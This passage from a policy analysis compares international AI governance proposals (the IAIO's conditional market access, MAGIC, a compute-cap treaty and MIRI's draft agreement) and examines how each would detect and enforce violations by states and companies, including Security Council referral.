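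The bans prevent free-riding only "to some extent". They apply only once the IAIO has withdrawn a certificate, and a board of governments that dislikes the bans can decline to withdraw it. The IAEA's Board did something similar when it discussed South Korea's and Egypt's undeclared experiments but reported neither country. A severe automatic penalty gives the board more reason to hesitate. Members can also free-ride on enforcement by quietly continuing to trade with a decertified state. The IAIO then has to decertify those members too, and the remaining members have to give up more trading partners.

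### What one large exit does

The size of the penalty depends on which states take part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's AI trade is worth 100 a year, 80 of it with certified states. If the country loses its certificate and all certified states fully enforce the bans, it loses 80. If a large market that accounts for 30 of the 80 then leaves the IAIO, that market is free to trade with the decertified country again, and the loss falls to 50.

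The exit can also give the remaining members a reason to leave. Suppose that following the IAIO's standards costs a member with the same pattern of trade 10 a year. In the strong version, the member must also give up its trade with uncertified states. Before the exit, it has 70 if it stays (80 in trade less 10 in costs) and would have only 20 if it left. After the exit, it must stop trading with the departed market, so it has 40 if it stays (50 less 10). If it left, it would have 50, because it could trade with both the departed market and the other uncertified states.

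More generally, let $m$ be the part of the country's 100 in trade that is with certified states, and $K$ the cost of following the standards. In the strong version, membership pays only if

$$m - K > 100 - m, \quad\text{or}\quad m > \frac{100 + K}{2}$$

If $K$ is 10, certified states must account for more than 55 of the 100. Each state that leaves lowers $m$ for the remaining members, so one large departure can make leaving worthwhile for several others.

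Trager and colleagues themselves warn that the exit of a key state could start a cascade that reduced the strong agreement to the weaker version, "if it survived at all". They add that a few large markets might be enough to trigger it.

The example also shows why the basic version could survive. Under that version, a member may trade with everyone, so it has 100 less 10, or 90, regardless of who leaves. If certified states cut off a fraction $q$ of their trade with outsiders, a country that leaves loses $qm$, so membership is worthwhile if $qm$ exceeds $K$. With $m$ at 50, certified states need to cut off only slightly more than a fifth of that trade. If they all free-ride, $q$ is zero and the certificate is worth nothing.

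| Value to the country each year | Certified states have 80% of its trade | Certified states have 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong version, member | 70 | 40 |
| Strong version, outside | 20 | 50 |
| Basic version, member that restricts nothing | 90 | 90 |
| Basic version, outside, if certified states cut off half their trade with it | 60 | 75 |

In the table, trade is the only reason to join. A government that values the safety rules for their own sake would put up with a larger loss before leaving.

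The strong version has a similar problem at the start. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could found the IAIO and include a commitment to ban imports among its standards. If the founders did only 40 per cent of their AI trade with one another, each would have to give up the other 60 per cent on joining. The full report has a better answer. It would make the restrictions compulsory only after some lead time, so the founders could begin with the basic version and switch once most large markets had joined.

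### Planes, ships and banks

The authors took the idea from three existing organisations, each of which judges governments and leaves the consequences to others.

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground a plane, but national authorities can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities. Like the IAIO's audits, these cover the country, not the individual airline, according to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* defines two ratings, Category 1 for countries that oversee their airlines in line with ICAO's standards and Category 2 for those that do not.

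Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can bar a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. The consequence is usually milder. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not start new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Israel's airlines faced the same limit until the FAA upgraded the country's rating in 2012, which also let them carry American airlines' flight codes, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1*. The FAA can also inspect a country's planes more often and, if the problems persist, recommend that the Department of Transportation suspend or revoke the airlines' permission to fly, according to the reference article *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*.

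Two features of this system would be useful for AI. First, its penalties are graded. A board would find it easier to bar a state's companies from launching anything new abroad than to close every market to them overnight. Second, the United States applied the rule to Israel, a close ally, which suggests that a technical rating can withstand some political pressure. National authorities can also act quickly. In 2015 Britain stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after a charter plane from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

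China also uses ICAO's standards in its own law, and accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the licences meet those standards. So the two countries that matter most for frontier AI already enforce one international body's standards through national law. But both want to prevent plane crashes, and neither sees air safety as a race against the other.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, audits governments but cannot enforce its recommendations. If a state stops complying with important IMO standards, port authorities in other countries can detain its ships or refuse them entry. Foreign ships that use its ports may also face inspections and delays elsewhere, which gives their owners a reason to avoid those ports.

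The FATF's penalties are the least formal. The FATF puts countries with weak rules on a grey list while they work to improve, and the most serious cases on a black list. It does not ask banks to make extra checks on grey-listed countries, and its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. Banks decide how much risk a listed country poses. According to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), Algeria and Namibia left the grey list in June 2026 after fixing the problems in their action plans, while Iran and North Korea remained on the black list. The lists seem to work on governments that want normal banking, but much less on those that have already accepted isolation.

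Trager and colleagues cite figures as evidence that these systems work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries that complied with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Better engines and radar must account for much of the fall in accidents. The FATF figure measures only compliance, and Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell how much this has reduced money laundering.

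### What 224 studies of treaties found

For more systematic evidence, the report cites a 2022 review by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, according to Steven Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

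The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration, so the team converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This puts the results on one scale, but a small effect can have a high score if it was measured very precisely.

The team then compared six kinds of treaty. Those on trade and finance had measurable effects in the intended direction, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. In these five areas, the team tested provisions for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement, and only enforcement made a difference. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of what the team counted as enforcement.

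Trager and colleagues read the review as showing that agreements with "enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance laws" are the most likely to achieve their aims. This combines two separate findings. Treaties about trade and finance tended to work, and Mathieu Poirier, who co-wrote the review, told Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*) that they worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. Enforcement provisions helped in the other areas. The IAIO would be a safety agreement that uses trade bans as its penalty, and the review did not test agreements of that kind separately.

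The enforcement finding still gives the IAIO some support, because losing a certificate resembles expulsion. It gives less support to designs that rely on monitoring alone, since oversight and transparency provisions showed no measurable benefit. But the finding is only a correlation, and governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, as Downs and colleagues would predict.

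Two other findings in the review raise doubts about the IAIO. Maritime treaties, the IMO's field, were among those with no measurable effect, although Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that researchers may have studied some treaties too little to detect one. The effects were also largest at signing, smaller at ratification, and absent once a treaty was in force. They think this means that negotiations may influence governments more than the law that follows. This matters for the IAIO because its penalty depends on governments applying trade laws for years.

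In their review of treaties, Poirier and Hoffman report that smaller negotiating groups seemed to produce more effective agreements, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can sign. This supports the plan to begin with a few countries. However, the review covered only treaties, and Harack counts it as an advantage that the IAIO would not need one, so the finding may not apply.

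### The military exception

The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as all AI except systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They chose this limit partly because private companies led the field, with American firms investing about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. They also did not want civilian rules to wait for arms control, which is slow and often fails. They hoped that civilian standards would influence the armed forces, which rely on much of the same technology.

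A government that wanted to keep the secret model in the hypothetical case could easily use the exception by putting the project under its defence ministry, which would place the model outside the IAIO's remit. The line between civilian and military AI was already hard to draw by July 2025, when the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A commercial model that an army buys would presumably still be civilian, but a version that the company builds to the army's specifications might not be.

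This limits the dangers that conditional market access can address. Conditional access could discourage a country from attracting business with lax rules, one of the main concerns in the paper. But a government that wants powerful AI for its armed forces faces no penalty under the IAIO, as long as it keeps the work inside the state.

### Stopping software at a border

Customs officers can inspect or hold a shipment of chips, but users can download an AI model or query one that runs on a server abroad. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they expect that export controls will have to evolve to deal with it.

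The import ban is even harder to enforce, because it covers products made with the help of AI as well as AI itself. If engineers used an uncertified country's model to design a car, nothing in the finished car would show it. The paper cites the timber trade, where auditors follow wood from the forest to the shop because nobody can tell certified planks from others by sight, and also mentions technical standards that record where a digital file came from. Both methods require everyone in the supply chain to cooperate, and a manufacturer that saves money with a banned model has a reason to leave it out of the records.

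Governments could have more success inside their own borders. They could fine companies that use models from uncertified states, or require cloud providers and app stores to drop those models. Large companies would mostly obey. Models that anyone can download and run would still get through, since there is no seller to punish and the user may be anonymous. Delangue told the Security Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model against a cyberattack. If China had no certificate, a ban would have to stop that kind of import, and few governments would want to prosecute a company for it.

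Export bans on chips are more practical, so the export half of the design would probably carry most of the weight.

### Would the bans be legal?

According to the report's appendix, the restrictions would appear to comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Those rules let governments restrict trade to protect their essential security interests, or to protect life and health if the restrictions do not discriminate arbitrarily. They also favour technical rules based on international standards, which the IAIO would supply.

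A state that lost its certificate could still bring a complaint. A WTO panel might then apply a "necessity test", which weighs how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The paper expresses confidence in the importance of the aim and says the restrictions would probably pass if they reduced the risks.

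The question about alternatives looks harder than they allow. A ban on a whole country's AI also blocks products whose makers followed every rule, and governments could instead test and certify products individually. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends a similar scheme, in which accredited private bodies certify AI systems and countries recognise one another's certificates. A complaining state could cite such a scheme as a less restrictive alternative. The best reply is that product tests cannot reveal a dangerous model that a company has trained but not yet sold.

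A small group of founding states might also lose the advantage of an "international" standard. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, WTO judges refused to treat a standard as international because countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. The IAIO could avoid this by letting any state apply. Losing a case might not matter much, because the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of judges. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

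### What governments have built since

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to set milestones at the AI safety summit Britain was planning for late 2023, and to agree on the organisation's structure within six months. The summit's joint declaration on risks did not create a certifying body.

National laws have expanded since then, but they still differ too much to certify easily. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 127 prohibitions. Most concern manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice, where older laws already forbid the conduct. Only a handful of jurisdictions have bans based on what a model can do. The jurisdictions also differ on whether there are any consequences when an evaluation finds a problem. Most would probably need new laws to meet a standard based on the computation used in training.

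The United States would also be difficult to certify because its states pass their own AI laws. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that 42 states introduced AI bills in 2025 and that fewer than a tenth of the bills it tracked became law. An auditor would have to decide whether differing state laws amount to a national system, and whether California should lose its exports because of a failure in Texas.

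Some of what states would need to enforce rules through trade restrictions exists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether their accreditation bodies have signed agreements to recognise foreign certificates, whether they have AI cooperation agreements with other governments, and whether they review AI services from abroad or set conditions for market access. A country could do well on all of these without promising to cut off trade with any other country.

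The nearest thing to the IAIO's export ban was a US rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, that sorted countries into groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats the rule as a sign that governments are willing to make market access depend on verifiable compliance. This is a generous reading, since the most favoured group consisted of close American allies and a country could not join it just by regulating AI well. The withdrawal also shows how fragile this kind of enforcement is when one country supplies most of the chips, because a change of government there can end the penalty for everybody.

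### A country with its own chips and customers

Conditional market access works best on a country that sells AI abroad and buys its chips from others. It works less well on large countries, which do much of their business at home. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country's AI companies earn 70 per cent of their revenue at home and that certified states account for 80 per cent of the rest. Losing the certificate would cost them 24 per cent of their revenue, compared with 80 per cent if they sold only abroad. A government that expected a military or commercial lead from breaking the rules might accept that loss.

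Decertifying the United States would be possible in principle. American companies depend on chips made in Taiwan and on Dutch machines for making them, so other certified states would have something to withhold. But those states rely on American models, cloud services and military protection, and would give up far more than they do when they refuse a Costa Rican airline a new route. The United States also corresponds to the large market in the earlier example, whose departure could set off the cascade.

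China has a large home market, trains its own frontier models and is trying to replace foreign chips. It also already faces much of the penalty, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes American chip controls as a de facto constraint on its access to computing power. The threat of an export ban therefore adds little. Offering to lift the existing controls in return for certification might be a strong incentive, but Trager and colleagues expected a certificate to be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports. China could then meet every IAIO standard and still be unable to buy the chips.

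## Proposals to ban large training runs, and who would enforce the ban

Trager and colleagues expected companies to keep training frontier models under licence. In October and November 2023, other writers proposed banning the largest training runs altogether. Such a ban would make violations easier to prove, because inspectors would only have to show that a run exceeded the size limit, not that the developer was careless. It wouldn't settle who would stop an illegal run, or what would happen to a government that refused to stop one.

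### One laboratory, and a moratorium for everyone else

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a compute threshold, and the paper suggested $10^{24}$ operations. Two months earlier, Trager and colleagues had chosen the same figure as the point at which a developer would need a licence.

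Each member state would use its national law to order the cloud providers on its territory, which rent out computing power, to prevent any training run above the limit, and the members would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, because the providers already track the size of their customers' runs.

That might not catch the firm in the hypothetical case, which recorded one large run as several dozen small jobs. A provider may also not want to refuse. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would have to block its own run.

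The proposal does name a consequence for states. Members would put export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment for "non-signatory states or non-compliant signatory countries". OpenAI's post had nothing comparable. But Hausenloy and colleagues did not say who would decide whether a member was complying. Each government could presumably decide for itself, and the few governments that control the supply of chips would then decide for everyone. The paper mentions the Security Council only in its reference list, in the title of a speech.

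"Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC): A Proposal for International Coordination on AI" states that it does not address "the specific legislative strategies and rules needed to enforce a ban". In its scenario, the United States and a few other countries would first impose national moratoriums and later turn them into a treaty. The only prison sentences it mentions are for MAGIC scientists who leak classified information.

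### A kill switch in national hands

Miotti repeated the plan in *Taking control* (2023), a report for the British AI safety summit written with Akash Wasil of the campaign group Control AI. Under their plan, MAGIC would be responsible for a global compute cap and for the equipment and procedures of an emergency "kill switch". Officials would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and then halt a training run or withdraw a model from use.

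In practice, the switch is a government's instruction to the developer or its cloud provider to stop. Regular drills would show how long this took. In one suggested drill, the government would have OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Response speed received less attention in the other 2023 proposals. The switch works only if the government wants to use it and can make the company obey.

Miotti and Wasil sharply criticised the safety policies that AI companies had begun to write for themselves because these involved "no accountability or enforcement if companies break their agreements". The same criticism applies to their own treatment of states. Member countries would have to show the international organisation that they were complying, but the report does not explain what would happen to one that could not.

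Miotti's *Taking control* (2025), a later version whose timetable still counts from the 2023 summit, covers countries outside the agreement in more detail. Export controls and "typical diplomatic means (e.g., sanctions)" would encourage them to join, and MAGIC would offer its expertise to those that did. Members would also use "typical diplomatic measures" to prevent outsiders from building AI smarter than humans.

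Sanctions are much milder than the airstrike Yudkowsky suggested in March, although Miotti and Wasil also feared human extinction. Sanctions are slow, as the Iranian case showed.

Under the timetable, a second summit would meet within six months to consider a treaty, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within twelve. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024 but signed no such treaty.

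### A treaty that postpones its own enforcement

In November, Miotti (2023) set out a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" in fourteen articles, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Each party would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above $10^{24}$ operations and regulate those above $10^{21}$. The ban covers military as well as civilian systems, so a government could not escape it by moving a project to its defence ministry, as it could under the IAIO's rules.

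Several articles bear on what happens after a breach.

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| II.5 | States monitor AI development, report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, and investigate credible threats | What the Council should do with a report |
| IV | States prepare and test plans to halt a dangerous training run | What happens if a state does not use its plan |
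| V.1 | States take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty | Which measures |
| VI | States negotiate "in good faith" to create an agency whose main purpose is effective enforcement | The agency's powers, and any deadline |
| VIII.2 | States report suspected noncompliance | Who receives the report |
| XII | States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means | What follows if they cannot agree |
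| XIII | A state may withdraw six months after giving notice | Whether it may do so to escape a penalty |

Article II.5 is unusual among the 2023 proposals because it sends cases to the Security Council. It concerns an "individual or group" suspected of developing a highly dangerous system. This fits the firm in the hypothetical case, but the firm's own government would hardly need the Council's help to close a data centre. If a government was running the project, it would have to report itself or a rival would have to report it. Nobody would make a finding first, so the Council would receive only one state's suspicion.

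Article VI of Miotti's treaty leaves enforcement to later negotiations, and a promise to negotiate in good faith is a weak obligation. The NPT contains a similar promise on nuclear disarmament, and more than fifty years later all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. Miotti's treaty would also enter into force sixty days after the second country ratified it, so the ban could begin long before the agency existed. No part of the treaty would lapse if the talks failed.

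Setting a limit before deciding how to enforce it could let two governments that agree on the limit start complying with it while others argue over inspectors and penalties. The NPT also left the details of inspection to separate agreements with the IAEA, but the IAEA already had its Board and reporting procedure by then, and the AI agency would start without either.

Miotti drew on the Chemical Weapons Convention for other provisions, but his draft contains no equivalent of the convention's penalties.

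*Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter from October 2023, had proposed something less detailed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, noted in its newsletter that leading AI experts were signing the letter in the weeks before the British summit. The letter lists four core components for a treaty: compute thresholds that fall over time, a shared laboratory for AI safety, access to safe models, and a Compliance Commission. The commission would be "responsible for monitoring treaty compliance", a narrower task than its name suggests. None of the four components is a penalty.

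### Why one missed run matters more under a ban

A licensing system can still work if some companies violate it. If a company trains a model without a licence, the regulator can fine it, test the model and tighten the rules. Most such models will do no great harm. Supporters of a ban fear a model that nobody could control once it existed, and fining the company would not make the model controllable.

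Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the point most strongly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They write that a breakout, meaning an attempt to build superintelligence before others can intervene, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the NPT, which most people count as a success even though four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons.

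A small calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose that inspectors detect a forbidden run in time with probability $p_d$, and that somebody then stops it with probability $p_s$. If there are $n$ independent attempts, the chance that none of them finishes is

$$(p_d \times p_s)^n$$

The next table sets $p_d$ at 0.95, which is generous, and varies the other two numbers. All of them are invented.

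| Chance that somebody stops a detected run | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 63% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 11% | under 0.1% |

In the middle row, between one and two runs in ten would get through. A licensing regulator might consider that a good result, but a ban would probably fail at that rate. Penalties help by reducing the number of attempts, but they cannot undo a finished run, so a ban needs someone with the power to interrupt a run in progress.

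The interruption would have to be quick. An H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would finish a run of $10^{24}$ operations in a little over two days, and the hypothetical firm's run, at three times the limit, in a week. The IAEA's latest referral of Iran took more than a year. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would take the same chips nearly eight months, which would give diplomats more time to act, but 100,000 chips would finish it in just over three weeks.

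The table exaggerates the danger by treating every forbidden run as a disaster. The limits are deliberately low. Scher and colleagues also use $10^{24}$ operations, partly because they think models of that size are still safe with today's methods. They estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025. So the first company to exceed it would probably not destroy the world. But if that company went unpunished, its competitors would have little reason to stay below the limit, and the margin of safety would shrink with each larger run.

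### How much domestic law and chip controls could do

Supporters of a ban can reply that ordinary law could deal with most violators without a world court. Hausenloy and colleagues quote the researcher Lennart Heim's 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a frontier model. Nearly all of them are companies with offices, bank accounts and executives whom the police can arrest, and a willing government could quickly close their data centres.

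Chip controls also work on developers who would ignore the law, because they can't start a large run without chips, even if their government allows it. Only a few firms make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a handful of cooperating governments could deny them to most of the world. Chip controls address the timing problem better than any penalty because they work before the run begins.

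The reply is convincing about companies and small countries. It is much weaker about a government that already has the chips and wants the model, because that government would be the violator and its police would be guarding the data centre.

Chip controls may also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. After five years at that rate, training that now takes $10^{24}$ operations would take about $4 \times 10^{21}$, which sixteen H100s could complete in about six days at half their peak speed. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues would leave a group of chips that small unmonitored.

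They would therefore restrict research on better training methods as well as training itself. They admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. A ban on research is harder to enforce than one on large data centres, since the evidence may be in a few people's heads. They would rely on interviews, informants and intelligence agencies, and they think at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

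### A pause that each government would enforce

Some later drafts are more specific about who judges a violation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) reviewed earlier proposals, including the compute cap treaty, and recommended its own conditional treaty. Training above a threshold would be legal if it passed inspection. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and examine models during development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the country concerned would have to ensure that the developer paused.

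In their summary, Scholefield and colleagues give a network of institutes "authority to pause development", but the treaty's provisions give the institutes less power. The institutes decide whether the risk is acceptable, while the states "bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions", including any pause. A state would breach its obligations to the others by failing to act on an institute's decision, and the treaty names nobody to determine whether that has happened.

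The institutes may not be independent judges either. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so countries would have to accept one another's results. An American institute would then probably decide whether an American model was too dangerous. China had no official institute at the time, although researchers had identified five organisations that together did similar work.

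Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. They regard trade and shared benefits as the most promising incentives for joining, but their provisions use neither as a penalty for a member that lets a dangerous run continue. The draft improves on the 2023 texts in deciding when a run must stop, but adds little on how to respond to a government that refuses to comply.

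### MIRI's draft and the use of force

The MIRI draft of November 2025 goes furthest. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, and runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work.

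The draft makes a violation easier to prove through a presumption that none of the 2023 proposals included. If developers exceed the limits without the technical body's permission, the parties "shall" assume that the developers aim to create superintelligence, so an accused state could not argue that it had broken the limit for a harmless purpose. A state that discovers a forbidden run must also report it and halt it at once, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval.

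Miotti's treaty prohibits possessing or using any model above the threshold. Anyone can download some of these models, so a state could be in breach from the day it joined. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, avoids this problem by letting people keep using these models and prohibiting only substantial further training.

If a state persists in a violation, the draft provides a process for settling disputes and then "Protective Actions". Scher and colleagues describe a sequence in which countries start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. To prepare for this, the draft requires states to move every group of more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities within 120 days. Inspectors could monitor the chips there, and other countries could disable them more easily if necessary. Scher and colleagues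 expect that data centres could usually be shut down without much harm to people nearby.

Under Article I, every party also promises to assist "reasonable measures" against a project in a non-member state, or at least not to impede them. This resembles snapback in the Iran deal in that governments would give up some of their freedom to obstruct a response before they knew whom it would affect. They would still have to agree on which measures were reasonable.

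The arrangement is weakest against its two leading members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues compare the Executive Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board decides by majority. The Executive Council has two members, needs consensus to act, and lets either member veto the technical body's decisions, which makes it more like the Security Council. The United States could veto an order from the technical body to stop an American training run. The Executive Council also approves challenge inspections, which are inspections of a site that another party suspects. If the consensus rule covers these, China could refuse one on its own territory.

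The veto would not fully protect a violator. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to verify and enforce the agreement in parallel, so each could act on what its own intelligence services had found. This would avoid the paralysis that has followed the referral of Iran, but the accuser would also judge the case. Sanctions between the two largest economies would be costly for both, and an attack on a data centre could lead to war between nuclear powers, so a government thinking of cheating might reasonably doubt that the other would do either.

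Scher and colleagues do not claim that the enforcement they propose would always work. They say the political will for the agreement is missing, and they would build up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency. Even with the full agreement in force, they write, leaders might have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

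## Who named the Security Council, and whether the others implied it

Miotti's treaty was one of the few 2023 proposals that gave the Security Council any role. Yet a reader of the IAIO report could easily conclude that the idea was common by August. In a short passage on alternatives to their own plan, Trager and colleagues mention "proposals" for an institution that would inspect all AI activities, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, "referring violations to the UN Security Council". Their footnote cites OpenAI's post and the July survey by Ho and colleagues.

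Neither text contains such a clause. OpenAI mentions neither the UN nor referral. Ho and colleagues never mention the Council, even in footnotes or references. They mention the IAEA only as a partial parallel for inspecting data centres, as one of three organisations that resemble their governance body, and as the owner of a bank of nuclear fuel. They list the Atomic Development Authority from Baruch's 1946 plan alongside the fuel bank, but only as an example of an organisation that would have controlled a dangerous technology.

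Trager and colleagues also overstate how much the proposed agencies would cover. OpenAI wanted an authority only for efforts above a threshold, and Ho and colleagues wanted to focus on the most advanced systems. Elsewhere, Trager and colleagues write that an "IAEA for AI" would apply to military as well as civilian uses, again citing OpenAI. OpenAI's phrase "any effort" could include a military project, but the post never mentions armed forces.

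Trager, Ho and Carnegie wrote both academic papers, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the July survey. They probably described what the IAEA does and then cited texts that had compared an AI agency with it. The slip affects their argument because they then present the IAIO as quicker than an agency that refers cases to the Council. The authority OpenAI proposed could restrict a model directly, which in theory would be quicker than either.

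### How Trager and colleagues judged referral

Trager and colleagues were unsure whether referral counts as enforcement. In a table comparing several institutions, they mark whether each one performs a given function, does not perform it, or is an unclear case. Their example of an unclear case is the IAEA, which only refers violations to the Council. The Council then "potentially takes action", and they write that one could count this process as enforcement. Treating referral and Council action as separate steps is simpler, since the Council votes separately on any sanctions.

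When they discuss incentives, they do treat the process as enforcement, carried out by states. They write that a referral sometimes results in military action, but that this is contentious and takes time. "Sometimes" overstates the record, since the Council did not authorise force after the referrals of North Korea, Iran or Syria. They may have had Iraq in mind, which the Board reported to the Council in 1991. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 and invaded it in 2003, but the Council had imposed its own disarmament terms after the Gulf War, and it passed no new resolution authorising either attack.

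They are on firmer ground about time. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, and the Council imposed its first sanctions about 15 months later. Trager and colleagues report that the size of AI models was doubling every ten months. At that rate, between a finding and the first sanctions, models would grow by a factor of

$$2^{15/10} \approx 2.8$$

A slow penalty can still deter a government that is sure it will be punished, but it can't interrupt a training run or limit what the developer does with the model before the penalty takes effect.

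The IAIO would be much faster than the IAEA only against companies. A national regulator could suspend a company's licence within days. If the government protected the company, the IAIO would have to decide whether to withdraw the country's certificate, a decision that could take as long as an IAEA vote.

Trager and colleagues' remaining objection to referral is that it is "highly politicized". They give no example, but the votes on Syria and Iran support the objection, since Russia and China voted against referring two governments they had close relations with. A vote to withdraw a certificate would face similar pressure. They would put technical experts and civil society groups on the IAIO's board alongside states, and they consider making it a private non-profit or a public-private partnership. This might make the finding less political, but governments would still have to apply the trade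 bans.

### What the permanent members agree on

Trager and colleagues doubt that the IAIO should be a UN organisation, because the Council's permanent members disagree more about AI than about nuclear power or aviation. All five have nuclear weapons and want to stop other countries from getting them, but a government might use AI inspections to learn what a rival's best companies can do.

The contrast is real, but governments have disagreed more over nuclear cases than this suggests. Russia and China voted to refer Iran in 2006 and voted against doing so in 2026. Governments can agree that nuclear weapons should not spread and still disagree about whether to punish a particular country.

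In a footnote, Trager and colleagues add that the permanent members share some interests in AI too. They all want to prevent a global catastrophe and to keep smaller actors from threatening them with AI, for instance by using openly published models.

The Council acted on a shared interest of this kind in 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution on AI might be possible, because the permanent members would mainly be restraining others. They might still argue about which models to restrict, since American and Chinese companies publish many of the open models.

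So referral could be of some use against a small country that lets a private group build something dangerous.

### What "something like an IAEA" could mean

OpenAI's phrase could refer to the IAEA's whole procedure, to its inspections alone, or loosely to any international body that oversees a dangerous technology.

A call for an "IAEA for AI" can reasonably be read as including referral to the Security Council. The IAEA has a published Statute, so someone who names the agency may expect readers to fill in its main features. OpenAI's post ended its list of powers with "etc.", mentioned "backing power", and did not rule out referral.

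But the powers OpenAI listed don't fit the IAEA's procedure well, because they apply to developers, while a referral to the Security Council concerns a state. OpenAI's suggestion that companies could start voluntarily works for audits and safety tests, but a referral requires a prior finding by an international body.

The inspection-only reading has more support. OpenAI's list of powers includes inspecting, auditing and testing, and its post then discusses tracking compute and energy. Marcus and Reuel singled out the IAEA's "inspection rights". Ho and colleagues compared IAEA safeguards only with searching for and inspecting large data centres. iGlobenews' *IAEA Safeguards* proposes an agency whose mandate would be the "objective and independent verification of national AI systems".

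This reading fits Ho and colleagues' remark about safeguards well, though they also used the IAEA as an example of a supplier. In a separate 2023 article, Law and Ho drew lessons from the agency's double mission to promote and control nuclear technology. The reading fits OpenAI's proposal less well, because an authority that can limit a model's release does more than inspect.

The authority OpenAI proposed resembles a national nuclear regulator more than the IAEA. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power stations and can order them to shut down. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits Altman with suggesting a version of that commission for AI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, with the IAEA idea. Altman had endorsed licences in the Senate six days before OpenAI's post. The post seems to give an international body the powers of a domestic regulator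 without the courts and police that make companies obey it.

Good evidence also supports the loose reading. OpenAI wrote of "something like" an IAEA and called the post its "initial thinking". In remarks that OODA Loop quoted from his tour that June, Altman spoke of "guard rails" without saying how anyone would enforce them.

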